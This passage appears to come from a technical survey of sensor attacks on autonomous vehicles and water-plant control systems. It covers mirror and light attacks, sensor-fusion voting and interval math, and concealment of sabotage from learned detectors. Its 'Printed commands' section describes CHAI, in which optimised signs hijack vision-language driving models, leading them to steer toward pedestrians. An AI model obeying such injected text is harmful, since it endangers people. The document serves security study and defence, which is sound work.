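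They also evaluated SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. LiDAR could in principle resolve the ambiguity, since a LiDAR point on the car at 10 metres matches only one of the candidate depths. But the fusion software would have to give that point more weight than a camera match that seems just as good. The shifts of 20 and 12 metres come from the ZED2, which has no LiDAR, so they do not show how much of the error fusion removes.

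### Mirrors and LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor assumes that each pulse travels in a straight line to a surface and back. A mirror breaks that assumption. If a pulse hits a mirror, continues to a wall and returns by the same route, the sensor calculates the distance

*d* = *d*(LiDAR to mirror) + *d*(mirror to wall)

and places a point that far along the original line of sight. With the mirror 8 metres ahead and the wall 5 metres from the mirror, the false point lies 13 metres ahead, behind the mirror. The mirror image of a fixed wall also stays in one place as the car moves. A tracker would therefore register a stationary object for as long as the line of sight passes through the mirror.

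Robotics researchers have long known that mirrors cause errors in LiDAR maps. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker could use mirrors against a car. In their phantom attack, a mirror reflects LiDAR pulses onto another surface, possibly the side of the car itself, so that an obstacle seems to stand in the car's path. In tests with a real vehicle running Autoware, false points from mirrors led to false detections and emergency braking.

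To hide a real obstacle, such as a traffic cone that marks damaged road, an attacker places a mirror between it and the LiDAR. If the mirror points at the sky, the pulses never return and the LiDAR records empty space where the cone stands. If it points at open ground, the pulses return from the ground, and the software may classify the road as clear. The mirror also blocks the camera's direct view of the cone, although the camera might still pick up the mirror's frame or an implausible reflection.

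The attacker needs no electronics or knowledge of the car's software, but must place the mirror before the car arrives, at an angle that suits the expected route and the sensor's height. The returned pulses are genuine, so neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting rejects them.

Other reflective materials can also remove LiDAR points, and researchers have misled detectors this way with aluminium mats. *Invisible but Detected*, by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, studies a related attack that fakes LiDAR shadows and proposes a way to detect the attack. Real shadows are the empty areas that objects normally leave behind them in a scan.

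### Flashing light and sensor films

Many cameras take several exposures of a scene and merge them into one image, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. A short exposure preserves detail in bright areas such as headlights, and a long one captures detail in shadows. The merging software is designed for lighting that stays constant across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed lamp to vary the lighting during the sequence.

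The light that the lamp adds to exposure *b* is

*Q_b* = *E* ∫ *p*(*t*) d*t*,

where *E* is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera, *p*(*t*) is 1 while the lamp is on and 0 while it is off, and the integral runs over the time of that exposure. One sensor design uses exposures of 43 and 0.043 milliseconds, so a flash is far more likely to fall within the long exposure than the short one. The two images then disagree about how bright the scene is.

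Each camera's software handles the disagreement between exposures differently. It might reject the overexposed long exposure and keep the short one, which captures almost nothing of a dark scene, so extra light can make the picture darker. On a Wyze security camera, the median brightness was 11.2 without the lamp, 68.2 under continuous light and 81.5 under randomly timed flashes, but 9.0 under the attack. All ten attack trials also triggered the camera's automatic response to poor visibility, while none of the twenty trials with continuous or random light did.

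The researchers tested seven cameras indoors. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames lost at least 80 per cent of their brightness compared with frames under continuous light. Images from two other cameras became much brighter instead. On a control camera without HDR, 27 per cent of frames lost at least half their brightness, but only 1 per cent lost 80 per cent or more. Some of the disturbance therefore comes from strong flashing light in general rather than from HDR's merging of exposures.

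An eighth camera was part of a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The device was in a parked car, with the lamp 3 metres in front of it. In 23 per cent of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with the background fell by 90.8 per cent. A pedestrian became brighter and stood out more, despite nearby glare. OpenPilot normally displayed a red path when an object blocked the way, but it displayed no path during the attack. Domeke and colleagues could not observe the software's internal state, so the experiment does not show that OpenPilot failed to detect an object.

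The attack depends heavily on darkness and close range. In simulation, its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and by day it stayed below about 8 per cent even at the closest settings. The light does not affect radar or LiDAR, which may still register a pedestrian, but they cannot replace the camera for reading a sign or the colour of a traffic light. A fused system, which the team did not test, might also keep giving the camera its usual weight, because the images still arrive in a valid format and trigger no error.

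As a defence, they compared the exposures before merging them and discarded any with abnormal brightness. In 756 simulated night scenes, the check caught every corrupted exposure and reduced the median brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent. But they corrupted only the long exposure in this test, and the prototype took 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that records 20 frames a second.

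Other attacks with timed light work because many cameras read an image row by row. Light that flickers too fast for people to notice then appears as stripes in the image. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that such stripes made a system misread a traffic sign in up to 94 per cent of frames as a vehicle passed. The attackers had to adjust the timing of the light to the camera and the vehicle's movement, whereas the HDR attack needs no exact synchronisation.

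An attacker who can touch the car can alter the light entering its sensors. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes the Perspective-Shift Attack, in which the attacker places a special tape over a camera or LiDAR. Researchers from Munich presented the attack in August 2026. A tape that bent all incoming light by one degree would make an object 30 metres away appear half a metre to one side. The attacker needs physical access, which limits the opportunities, but both kinds of sensor can be reached from outside the car and the owner may not notice the tape.

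### Printed commands

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. DriveLM, for example, gives the model images from six cameras and a series of questions, first about the objects in the scene and what they are likely to do, then about which action the car should take. Such a model can also read the text on signs and may treat it as an instruction.

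Burbano and colleagues exploit this with a method they call CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". A second language model proposes short phrases and receives feedback on how well each one worked. An optimiser then searches for the combination of phrase and colours that works best across a set of images. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's internals, but must know its task and the instructions its developers gave it.

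On DriveLM, the signs produced the action the attacker wanted in 81.8 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and 54.7 per cent with InternVL, an open model. The team also tested the signs on images that the optimiser had not used and in two other tasks. Finally, they tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path.

Share of trials with the attacker's chosen output, in per cent:

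| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2 | 82 | 33 | 51 |
| Drone landing, new images | 0 | 71 | 22 | 52 |
| Drone tracking a car, new images | 0 | 91 | 15 | 67 |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4 | 88 | 17 | 54 |
| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the route | 4 | 93 | 17 | 42 |

InternVL gave the dangerous answer in a third of the DriveLM trials even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made few such errors without a sign but followed the signs more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

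The choice of words mattered more than the colours, but both contributed. In the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 6 per cent of trials with poorly chosen words in optimised colours, 26 per cent with good phrases in plain colours, and 73 per cent with the full method, which optimised both.

In several examples, the model described the danger correctly but still chose the dangerous action. In one DriveLM scene with pedestrians on a crossing, GPT-4o braked when there was no sign. With the sign, it still identified the pedestrians but chose to turn left, into their path. In the robot test, its output said that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign's message as evidence that doing so was safe. The success rates count only the chosen action, not how often the model had identified the hazard.

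Redundant sensors offer little protection against this kind of error. In simplified form, the system first produces a list of detected objects *D* and the text *m* from any signs, then chooses an action *g*(*D*, *m*). If the camera has already put the pedestrian in *D*, a LiDAR that confirms the detection could make the system more certain that someone is on the crossing, but it leaves *D* unchanged, so *g* returns the same wrong action.

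The LiDAR could help if it fed a separate safeguard that ignores the text, such as a rule against driving towards a detected person whatever the model recommends. Removing all text from the images would also stop the attack, but then the car could not obey a road worker holding up a sign. Accepting only authenticated instructions works in a household with a few known users but is impractical on a public street. Burbano and colleagues therefore argue that the system must judge whether an instruction suits its physical situation, rather than only filter commands out of each sensor's data.

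## How many sensors an attacker must falsify

The protection redundant sensors offer depends on how many an attacker must falsify at once and on the rule the system uses to combine their readings.

### Faults by chance and faults by choice

Suppose a car has three detectors, one each for its camera, LiDAR and radar, and each misses a hazard 2 per cent of the time. If they miss independently, the probability that all three miss the same hazard is 0.02³, or eight in a million, which is 2,500 times lower than for one detector alone.

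Multiplying the miss rates gives too low a figure if the misses have a shared cause. If one in ten of each detector's misses came from something that blinded all three together, such as dense spray from a lorry, the car would miss about 0.2 per cent of hazards, 250 times as many as if the misses were independent. A designer could try to estimate that share from enough test driving.

Test driving gives no such estimate for an attack, because the attacker chooses which sensors fail and when. Someone who has aimed a device at each of three sensors can make them all fail at once. Additional sensors protect the car because falsifying each one takes extra effort, such as setting up another device or producing another kind of signal. For attacks, the more useful figure is therefore the number of sensors an attacker must falsify at the same moment to change the system's judgement.

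Falsifying one sensor is often not enough, according to the survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), because an estimate fused from several instruments generally withstands even large errors in one of them. The survey also describes an attack on a system that estimated its inclination from three sensors. The attackers applied magnetic and acoustic interference to all three in a particular sequence, which defeated the fusion algorithm and let them control the estimate.

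### Any detector, or a majority

The car can combine reports from the three detectors in two ways. Under the "any" rule, it raises an alarm if at least one detector reports a hazard, while a two-of-three vote requires at least two reports. In this example, we assume that an attack raises a detector's miss rate from 2 to 80 per cent.

If the attacker targets only the LiDAR, the "any" rule fails only when all three detectors miss:

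0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00032, or 0.032 per cent.

The vote fails when at least two miss. Either the LiDAR misses along with one or both of the others, or the LiDAR detects the hazard and both of the others miss it:

0.8 × (1 − 0.98²) + 0.2 × 0.02² ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 per cent.

The same method gives the other rows of this table.

Share of hazards missed in the invented example, in per cent:

| Detectors attacked | "Any" rule | Two-of-three vote |
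|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0008 | 0.12 |
| One | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| Two, independently | 1.3 | 64.6 |
| Three, independently | 51.2 | 89.6 |
| Three, through one cause | 80 | 80 |

With one detector under attack, the vote misses slightly more hazards than a single healthy detector would. With two under attack, the vote misses most hazards, but the "any" rule still catches almost 99 per cent of all hazards because the third detector works normally.

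In the last row, a single cause fools all three detectors or none, so they behave like one detector and the choice of rule makes no difference. Compared with three independent attacks, this is worse for the "any" rule, because one attack can no longer fail while the other two succeed. It is slightly better for the vote, because all three detectors report the hazard whenever the common cause fails.

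The table, in which the "any" rule does better throughout, leaves out false alarms. Suppose each detector reports a hazard on an empty road 1 per cent of the time. The "any" rule then raises a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, and the vote with probability 0.03 per cent. If successive judgements were independent, a car making ten a second would raise a false alarm on average every 3.4 seconds under the "any" rule and every five and a half minutes under the vote. Successive judgements are not independent, and real systems wait for an object to persist over several frames, but the hundredfold difference shows why designers hesitate to brake on a single report.

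Phantom attacks widen the gap. If an attacker can make one detector report a false obstacle in 80 per cent of attempts, the "any" rule triggers an alarm in 80.4 per cent of attempts. The extra 0.4 points come from ordinary false alarms by the other two detectors. The vote triggers an alarm in 1.6 per cent of attempts.

The trade-off holds for any number of detectors. Let the alarm require at least *k* reports from *n* detectors. To create a phantom, an attacker has to falsify *k* of them. To hide a hazard that all of them would otherwise report, the attacker has to silence *n* − *k* + 1, so that only *k* − 1 reports remain. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1:

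| Rule for three detectors | To create a phantom | To hide a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Any one (*k* = 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three (*k* = 2) | 2 | 2 |
| All three (*k* = 3) | 3 | 1 |

Changing *k* therefore improves protection against either hidden hazards or phantom ones, but weakens it against the other. To withstand *q* falsified detectors in both cases, a system needs *n* to be at least 2*q* + 1, so it needs three detectors to withstand one falsified detector and five to withstand two. A designer can ease this trade-off by matching the response to the number of reports, for instance by slowing down after one and braking hard after two. An attacker who made one detector report a phantom hazard could then still slow the traffic, but could not force an emergency stop.

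### Combining ranges instead of votes

Two correct sensors measuring the same quantity, such as a distance or a pressure, rarely report exactly the same number, so a vote needs a rule for deciding when readings agree. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) solves this for programs that control industrial processes by turning each reading into an interval. Suppose a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, its reading is two seconds old, and the vessel's temperature can change by at most a tenth of a degree per second. The true temperature then lies within 0.7 degrees of the reading. A sensor counts as correct if its interval contains the true value and is not excessively wide.

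Suppose *n* sensors each report an interval for the same quantity, and at most *f* of them are wrong, meaning their intervals miss the true value. Then at least *n* − *f* intervals contain the true value, so it lies at a point where at least *n* − *f* intervals overlap. Marzullo's algorithm finds the lowest and highest such points and returns the interval between them.

For example, four sensors measure the distance to a stopped car that is 30 metres ahead, and an attacker controls sensor D:

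| Sensor | Interval, in metres |
|---|---|
| A | 28 to 32 |
| B | 29 to 33 |
| C | 27 to 31 |
| D (falsified) | 60 to 64 |

With *n* = 4 and *f* = 1, the algorithm looks for points that lie in at least three intervals. A, B and C overlap from 29 to 31 metres, so the result is that range. D does not overlap it, so the software can discard D as faulty. A plain average of the four midpoints would have put the car at 38 metres.

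A more careful attacker would make D report 31 to 35 metres. A, B and D would then overlap between 31 and 32 metres, extending the result to 29 to 32 metres. D's interval overlaps this result, so D avoids detection. The attacker cannot push the far end beyond 32 metres, because the false interval can extend the result only where it overlaps two correct intervals, and no two correct intervals overlap beyond that point.

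This protection depends on *f* being large enough. Suppose the attacker also controls C, and makes both C and D report 32.5 to 36.5 metres. The software, still set to allow for one false sensor, finds that B, C and D overlap from 32.5 to 33 metres. This range excludes the true distance but looks more precise than the earlier result, and the software discards A, which was correct.

If *f* does cover every false sensor, the result always contains the true value. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, confirmed this with a machine-checked proof. The remaining question is how wide the attacker can make the interval, and Marzullo's theorems give two thresholds:

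| Share of false sensors allowed for | Width of the result |
|---|---|
| Less than one third | No wider than some correct sensor's interval |
| At least one third, less than half | No wider than some sensor's interval, which may be a false one |
| Half or more | No limit |

The threshold is one half because at most *f* intervals can be false, so any point in *n* − *f* intervals lies in at least *n* − 2*f* correct ones. If *f* is less than half of *n*, the point lies in at least one correct interval. That interval also contains the true value, so the point's error cannot exceed the interval's width. This guarantee fails when *f* is half of *n*. If C and D both report 60 to 64 metres and the designer allows for two false sensors in four, the software must accept any point that lies in two intervals. A and B overlap from 29 to 32 metres and C and D from 60 to 64, so the result runs from 29 to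 64 metres, a range that contains the true distance but is almost useless.

Between the thresholds, the attacker can cause moderate damage. For example, suppose two correct sensors report intervals of 28 to 32 and 30 to 34 metres, and a false third sensor reports 0 to 100. Every point in either correct interval then lies in at least two intervals, so the result is 28 to 34 metres, which is 6 metres wide even though each correct interval is only 4. Rejecting implausibly wide intervals would prevent this particular attack. Without such a check, making the result as precise as some correct sensor takes four sensors to withstand one false one, and seven to withstand two.

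The controller must then decide how to act on a range. Marzullo discusses a reaction vessel with a relief valve that should open above a maximum pressure. Because an explosion is far worse than an unnecessary release, the valve should open if any value in the interval exceeds the maximum. If a catalyst is safe to inject only above a minimum pressure, the controller should inject it only when every value in the interval exceeds that minimum. A car that brakes whenever the obstacle might be too close works like the relief valve. It has the same drawback as the "any" rule, because an attacker can make the car brake unnecessarily just by widening the interval.

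Marzullo had already allowed for arbitrary failures, including apparently malicious ones. In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee studied an attacker who knows the fusion algorithm, wants to remain undetected and reads the other sensors' messages on a shared data bus. If the falsified sensor transmits last, the attacker can fit its interval to all the others, so the paper recommends that the most precise sensors transmit first. Ivanov and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, an attacker gains nothing by taking over the least precise sensors and can do the greatest damage with the most precise ones, so designers should protect those first. They tested the approach in simulation and on an unmanned ground vehicle.

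The algorithm also uses earlier measurements. If the previous result was 29 to 31 metres and the distance cannot have changed by more than 2 metres since then, the car must now be between 27 and 33 metres away, whatever the falsified sensor reports. Combining this range with the new readings can make the result much narrower and never makes it wider.

Marzullo's interval can jump when a reading barely changes. In the example with four sensors, if D reports 32 to 36 metres, then A, B and D overlap only at 32, and the result is 29 to 32. If D's near end moves to 32.01, the three no longer overlap and the far end of the result drops to 31. Such a jump is awkward for a controller that adjusts its braking continuously. Rushby generally prefers a later function by Schmid and Schossmaier, which keeps the guarantee and changes only slightly when the readings do.

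*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) handles sensors with no guaranteed error range by comparing groups of them. With *N* sensors and at most *q* attacked, it averages every possible group of *N* − *q* readings and measures how far the group's members lie from their average. If the readings are 30, 31 and 62 metres and at most one sensor is attacked, 30 and 31 each lie half a metre from their average, while the readings in the other pairs lie about 16 metres from theirs. The method requires *N* − 2*q* to be at least 1, the same majority of honest sensors as before, so that every group contains at least one honest sensor and any group that agrees closely must agree with an honest reading.

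### Recovering the state of a changing system

In the examples so far, every sensor measured the same quantity. But the state of a power grid or a vehicle consists of several quantities, and each sensor measures only some of them. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out how many falsified sensors such a system can withstand.

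Their model is linear. Let the vector *x*(*t*) be the state at step *t*, and *y*(*t*) the readings of *p* sensors. Without control inputs,

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*),

where the matrix *A* describes how the state changes and *C* what each sensor measures. The vector *e*(*t*) is the attack. Its entries are zero for honest sensors and can be any number, however large, for falsified ones. The attacker falsifies at most *q* sensors and keeps to the same ones throughout, but the defender does not know which.

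A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the state can be recovered from *q* falsified sensors only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2*q* sensors, and that some method of recovery exists whenever it does. In symbols, every nonzero difference *z* between two states must show up on more than 2*q* sensors:

|supp(*Cz*) ∪ supp(*CAz*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*ᵀ⁻¹*z*)| > 2*q*,

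where supp lists the sensors with a nonzero value and *T* is the number of time steps.

The factor of two arises because the attacker can falsify readings in either state. Suppose the attacker can falsify one sensor (*q* = 1), and states *a* and *b* produce different readings on only two sensors. In state *a*, the attacker changes the first of these sensors to what it would read in *b*. In state *b*, the attacker changes the second sensor to what it would read in *a*. Both cases produce the same readings, so no algorithm can tell which state the system is in. A third sensor that also distinguishes the states would resolve the ambiguity, because the attacker can falsify only one of the three.

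A system with *p* sensors can therefore never withstand *p*/2 or more falsified ones, and it may withstand far fewer. For example, a vehicle that moves at constant speed along a track, with three position sensors and two speed sensors, can withstand only one falsified sensor, although the *p*/2 limit would allow two. If the vehicle were 10 metres farther along the track at the same speed, only the three position sensors would read differently, so if an attacker falsifies two of them, the speed sensors cannot show which position is correct. The position sensors do help to protect the speed estimate, because speed can be calculated from a series of positions.

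Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all linear systems reach the maximum tolerance, just under half of the sensors, given enough time steps. "Almost all" means roughly that a system with randomly chosen numbers would reach it with probability 1. Engineers do not choose their numbers at random, and the paper's own test case is an exception. It is a standard model of a power network with five generators and 35 sensors, so the maximum tolerance would be 17. Of these sensors, 34 measure power flows and one measures the rotor angle of a generator. Without that angle, nobody can determine the state, so the guaranteed tolerance is zero unless the operator can protect that sensor.

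The team put it out of the attacker's reach and ran 200 simulations for each number of falsified sensors. Their method recovered the exact state every time with up to four falsified sensors, and in more than 90 per cent of runs with up to twelve. However, the falsified sensors were chosen at random. An attacker who knew the network would pick the most damaging twelve, so the 90 per cent figure is closer to a success rate against random faults.

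The best possible method finds the smallest set of falsified sensors that could explain all the readings, but this generally takes too long to compute. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the total size of the discrepancies between the readings and the model, which is much faster but may withstand fewer attacks. Checking how many falsified sensors a system can tolerate is also slow, because the straightforward algorithm may have to examine every subset of the sensors, and 35 sensors have more than 34 billion subsets.

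The paper largely rules out keeping a system stable under attack when its state can't be recovered from the sensor readings. If some controller that acts on those readings can bring the system to rest fast enough despite attacks on any *q* sensors, then the readings are also enough to recover the state.

### Why learned detectors do not meet the conditions

These theorems do not directly cover a neural network that looks for pedestrians in camera images. Fawzi and colleagues assume that *A* and *C* are known and that sensor readings depend linearly on the state. A camera image is not a linear function of a pedestrian's position, and it also depends on clothing, posture, shadows and everything else in the scene, so no engineer can write down a matrix that predicts the pixels.

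Their basic model also contains no noise, and Marzullo's requires every correct sensor to supply an interval that is certain to contain the true value. A learned detector supplies a box and a confidence score, neither of which offers that certainty. If it misses 2 per cent of hazards without any attack, it counts as a false sensor in those cases. With three such detectors, one of them under attack, at least one of the other two is wrong in about 4 per cent of scenes. More than one sensor is then false, so the guarantee, which assumes only one, no longer holds.

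Another obstacle is that a car's sensors do not all measure the same things. To withstand one falsified sensor out of three, the system must still work after any two are removed. A car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar would therefore have to recognise every relevant hazard with any one of them alone. Each may be able to detect a large vehicle ahead, but a radar cannot detect that a traffic light is red. Marzullo also acknowledged that his method did not yet cover sensors with discrete outputs, such as one that reports whether a door is open. A detector that reports whether a pedestrian is present also has a discrete output.

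Falsified sensors are harder to count with learned models. In the theorems, *q* is the number of falsified sensors, however the attacker reached them. If one printed pattern fools the detectors behind all eleven of a car's cameras, *q* is eleven, even though the attacker made only one object. A common cause like this can use up a system's whole tolerance for falsified sensors at once. Certified learned fusion is an attempt to prove limits for a trained model directly, without a linear description of the scene.

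Unlike the guarantees, the impossibility argument does not assume linearity. If a road with a pedestrian and an empty road produce different readings on at most 2*q* sensors, an attacker who can falsify *q* of them can create readings that could have come from either road, and no software can tell which road is real. A designer can make the car brake in every ambiguous case, but it will then sometimes brake for pedestrians who aren't there. Adding sensors that respond the same way to both roads does not help. Protection depends on how many sensors respond differently to danger and safety, which may be far fewer than the machine carries.

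### Concealing sabotage in a water system

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests this point quantitatively on water networks. The attacker sabotages pumps and valves while falsifying some of the sensor readings, so that a learned detector would classify the plant as normal.

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The operators train it only on normal readings, from which it learns how pressures, flows and tank levels vary together. It then reproduces normal readings accurately and abnormal ones badly. With *dᵢ* as the difference between the reading of sensor *i* and the network's reproduction of it, the detector computes

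ε = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *dₙ*²)/*n*

and raises an alarm when the average of ε over a short period exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a value that ε exceeded in only 0.5 per cent of the normal training data.

Averaging the errors can let an attacker hide sabotage by falsifying only the few sensors that reveal it. Suppose that sabotage produces a squared error of 0.5 on two sensors out of 82 and the usual 0.001 on the rest. The average is about 0.013, which triggers the alarm if the threshold is 0.005. If the attacker falsifies those two readings so that their errors fall to 0.001, the average also falls to 0.001 and the alarm doesn't go off. The other 80 sensors help only if their readings conflict with the two false ones.

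Erba and colleagues used two datasets. In BATADAL, a simulated water network produces 43 readings every 15 minutes, and the data cover a year of normal operation and 14 acts of sabotage. In WADI, a real test installation in Singapore produces 82 sensor readings every second, and the data cover 14 days of normal operation and 15 acts of sabotage over two days. Before any concealment, the detector flagged 60 per cent of the time steps under sabotage in BATADAL and 68 per cent in WADI, and it raised false alarms in about 1 per cent of normal time steps.

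The study compared three methods of concealment. In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day. A white-box attacker knows the detector and its threshold, finds the sensor with the largest error, replaces its reading with a better-fitting value from its normal range, and repeats this until the readings would no longer trigger the alarm. A black-box attacker knows only that the plant uses a detector of this general kind. This attacker records normal traffic, trains another autoencoder on it, and uses that network to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones, without querying the real detector.

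The team also limited which sensors the attacker could falsify. In one set of tests, the attacker controlled a fixed number of sensors, chosen to suit each act of sabotage. In another, the attacker controlled the sensors connected to one programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs one part of a plant. The second limit is more realistic because pumping stations and reservoirs can be kilometres apart, and an intruder may reach only one of them.

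Share of time steps under sabotage that the detector flagged, in per cent:

| Sensors falsified | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, none | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| BATADAL, 4 selected | 68 | 35 | 49 |
| BATADAL, 10 selected | 78 | 22 | 35 |
| BATADAL, 25 selected | 94 | 16 | 37 |
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| BATADAL, one controller's | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| WADI, none | 68 | 68 | 68 |
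| WADI, 2 selected | 49 | 25 | 29 |
| WADI, 4 selected | 44 | 12 | 27 |
| WADI, 10 selected | 65 | 8 | 32 |
| WADI, 30 selected | 89 | 7 | 45 |
| WADI, all 82 | 7 | 7 | 31 |
| WADI, one controller's | 64 | 12 | 36 |

Replay works well when the attacker controls every sensor, because the detector then receives a genuine record of a normal day. When the attacker controls only some of the sensors, replay often makes the attack easier to detect. Yesterday's pump readings do not fit today's tank levels, and this mismatch made the detector flag 94 per cent of the time steps in BATADAL when the attacker replayed 25 of the 43 sensors. The untampered sensors protect the plant in this case because the detector has learned how they relate to the others. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than about 95 per cent of the sensors, but their WADI figures are more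 mixed, since replaying only four sensors reduced detection from 68 to 44 per cent.

The other two methods avoid such contradictions. On WADI, a white-box attacker falsifying four sensors, about 5 per cent of the total, cut detection to 12 per cent. Falsifying 26 more lowered it only to 7 per cent. The black-box attacker concealed the sabotage slightly better by falsifying four sensors than by falsifying all 82. The team attributes this to some sets of sensors fitting the learned physical rules better than others.

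The way the sensors were chosen favoured the attacker. The team first ran the attacks without limits, noted which sensors the attacks changed most often for each act of sabotage, and then let the attacker falsify those. A real intruder would have to know in advance which sensors matter and be able to reach them. The tests with one controller don't give the attacker this advantage, and the black-box attack still reduced detection by more than two fifths on both datasets. When the attacker could also read only that controller's sensors, and so had to learn the plant's normal behaviour from them alone, the detector flagged 39 per cent of time steps in BATADAL and 45 per cent in WADI.

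Changing the detector did not help much. The team used the same black-box attack against two other kinds of neural network trained on BATADAL. With ten falsified sensors, detection fell from 63 to 29 per cent for one and from 67 to 38 per cent for the other. All three detectors had learned the same physical relationships, so readings that fit those relationships could pass all of them.

The rates in the table are per time step, so they overstate how often sabotage would go completely undetected. A detector that flags 12 per cent of a ten-minute episode still raises an alarm for over a minute in total, which an operator might well notice.

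In a live test on the Singapore installation, the team counted whole episodes instead. They repeated five acts of sabotage, lasting between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five without concealment, but none when either the white-box or the black-box method was used. The result shows that concealment works in real time, with the black-box method taking about 5 milliseconds of computing per set of readings. It does not show that concealment would work with only a few falsified sensors, because the attacker could falsify all 62 in use. The attacker also needed access to the plant's network. Authenticating every sensor's messages would prevent false readings from entering there, as Erba and colleagues note, but it would add costs to the plant's normal operation, and many devices in such plants are decades old and do not support it.

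## When one falsified sensor misleads a fused system

The guarantees for redundant sensors assume that every sensor has equal influence, which is rarely true in driving software. The software usually combines a camera and a LiDAR, and gives each the influence that made the system most accurate in ordinary driving. An attacker who controls one of them may be able to mislead the whole system, depending on the kind of attack and how the software merges the data.

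### Where the second sensor helps

If an attacker erases a car from the LiDAR data, the camera still records it. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helps. They assumed that an attacker had planted a Trojan, malicious hardware or code, inside the LiDAR to rewrite measured distances before they reached the car's computer. To remove an object, the Trojan replaces the object's distances with those of the background. They tested this attack on recorded drives from the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. On KITTI, the attack made a tracker that used only LiDAR miss an extra 0.49 objects per frame. Adding camera detections reduced this to 0.06, preventing almost nine in ten of these losses.

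Fusion did much better here than against the Physical Removal Attack, where the systems needed LiDAR points to place every box. The tracker in the newer study, EagerMOT, can match camera detections to objects it is already following, so a car that disappears from the LiDAR data may still be tracked. But the Trojan attacked only objects it had observed for at least four frames, so the tracker had probably already registered them. An object that never appeared in the LiDAR data would be a harder test, because a single camera image doesn't directly give its distance.

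The camera also helps against phantoms. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the attacker copies the LiDAR points of a partly hidden car and inserts up to 200 of them near the victim, regardless of what the camera shows there. Detectors that use only LiDAR often report the fake car. Three fusion models (Frustum-ConvNet, Frustum-PointNet and AVOD) generally reported it in less than 5 per cent of attempts. A fourth, EPNet, was vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

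### The frustum attack

Those false cars mostly failed because nothing in the camera image matched them. The frustum attack avoids this by placing false LiDAR points in line with a real object.

A point with coordinates (*X*, *Y*, *Z*), where *Z* is its distance ahead of the camera, appears in the image at

*u* = *fX*/*Z* and *v* = *fY*/*Z*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Multiplying all three coordinates by the same number leaves *u* and *v* unchanged, so all points along one line of sight land on the same pixel. A box around a car in the image therefore fixes the car's direction but not its distance. The lines of sight through the four corners of the box enclose a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance. Cut off at a near and a far end, this shape is a frustum. When the software projects LiDAR points onto the image, any point in the frustum falls inside the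 box.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 25 metres away is 72 pixels wide in the image. An object 2.3 metres wide and 32 metres away is also 72 pixels wide, so the box fits both.

In one KITTI scene, a real car was 25 metres away and had 238 LiDAR points. Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 false points in a random pattern about 7 metres behind it. Frustum-PointNet then detected a car at the false points and none at the true position. It allows only one object per camera box, so the false detection replaced the real one. A planner using this output would place the car ahead about 7 metres farther away than it was.

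The attacker needs to know roughly where a real object is, but nothing about the victim's software. The team tested the attack on three LiDAR-only models and the four fusion models. For every vehicle in KITTI's validation set that a model normally detected, they varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and placed them from 10 metres in front of the vehicle to 30 metres behind it, for a total of over 75 million attacks. On all seven models, nearly every vehicle 15 to 40 metres away had at least one combination of point count and placement that produced a phantom. On every model except EPNet, about half of the vehicles at 35 metres had a combination that hid the real vehicle.

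| Fusion system | How it combines the sensors | False car unrelated to the image | Frustum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | Camera selects a region of the point cloud | Mostly resisted | Phantoms and hidden vehicles, with fewer phantoms at 40 to 60 metres |
| Frustum-PointNet | Camera selects a region of the point cloud | Mostly resisted | Phantoms and hidden vehicles |
| AVOD | Early fusion | Mostly resisted | Phantoms and hidden vehicles |
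| EPNet | Early fusion | Vulnerable | Phantoms, but fewer hidden vehicles |
| Apollo | Late fusion | Not tested | Braked for a phantom in simulation |

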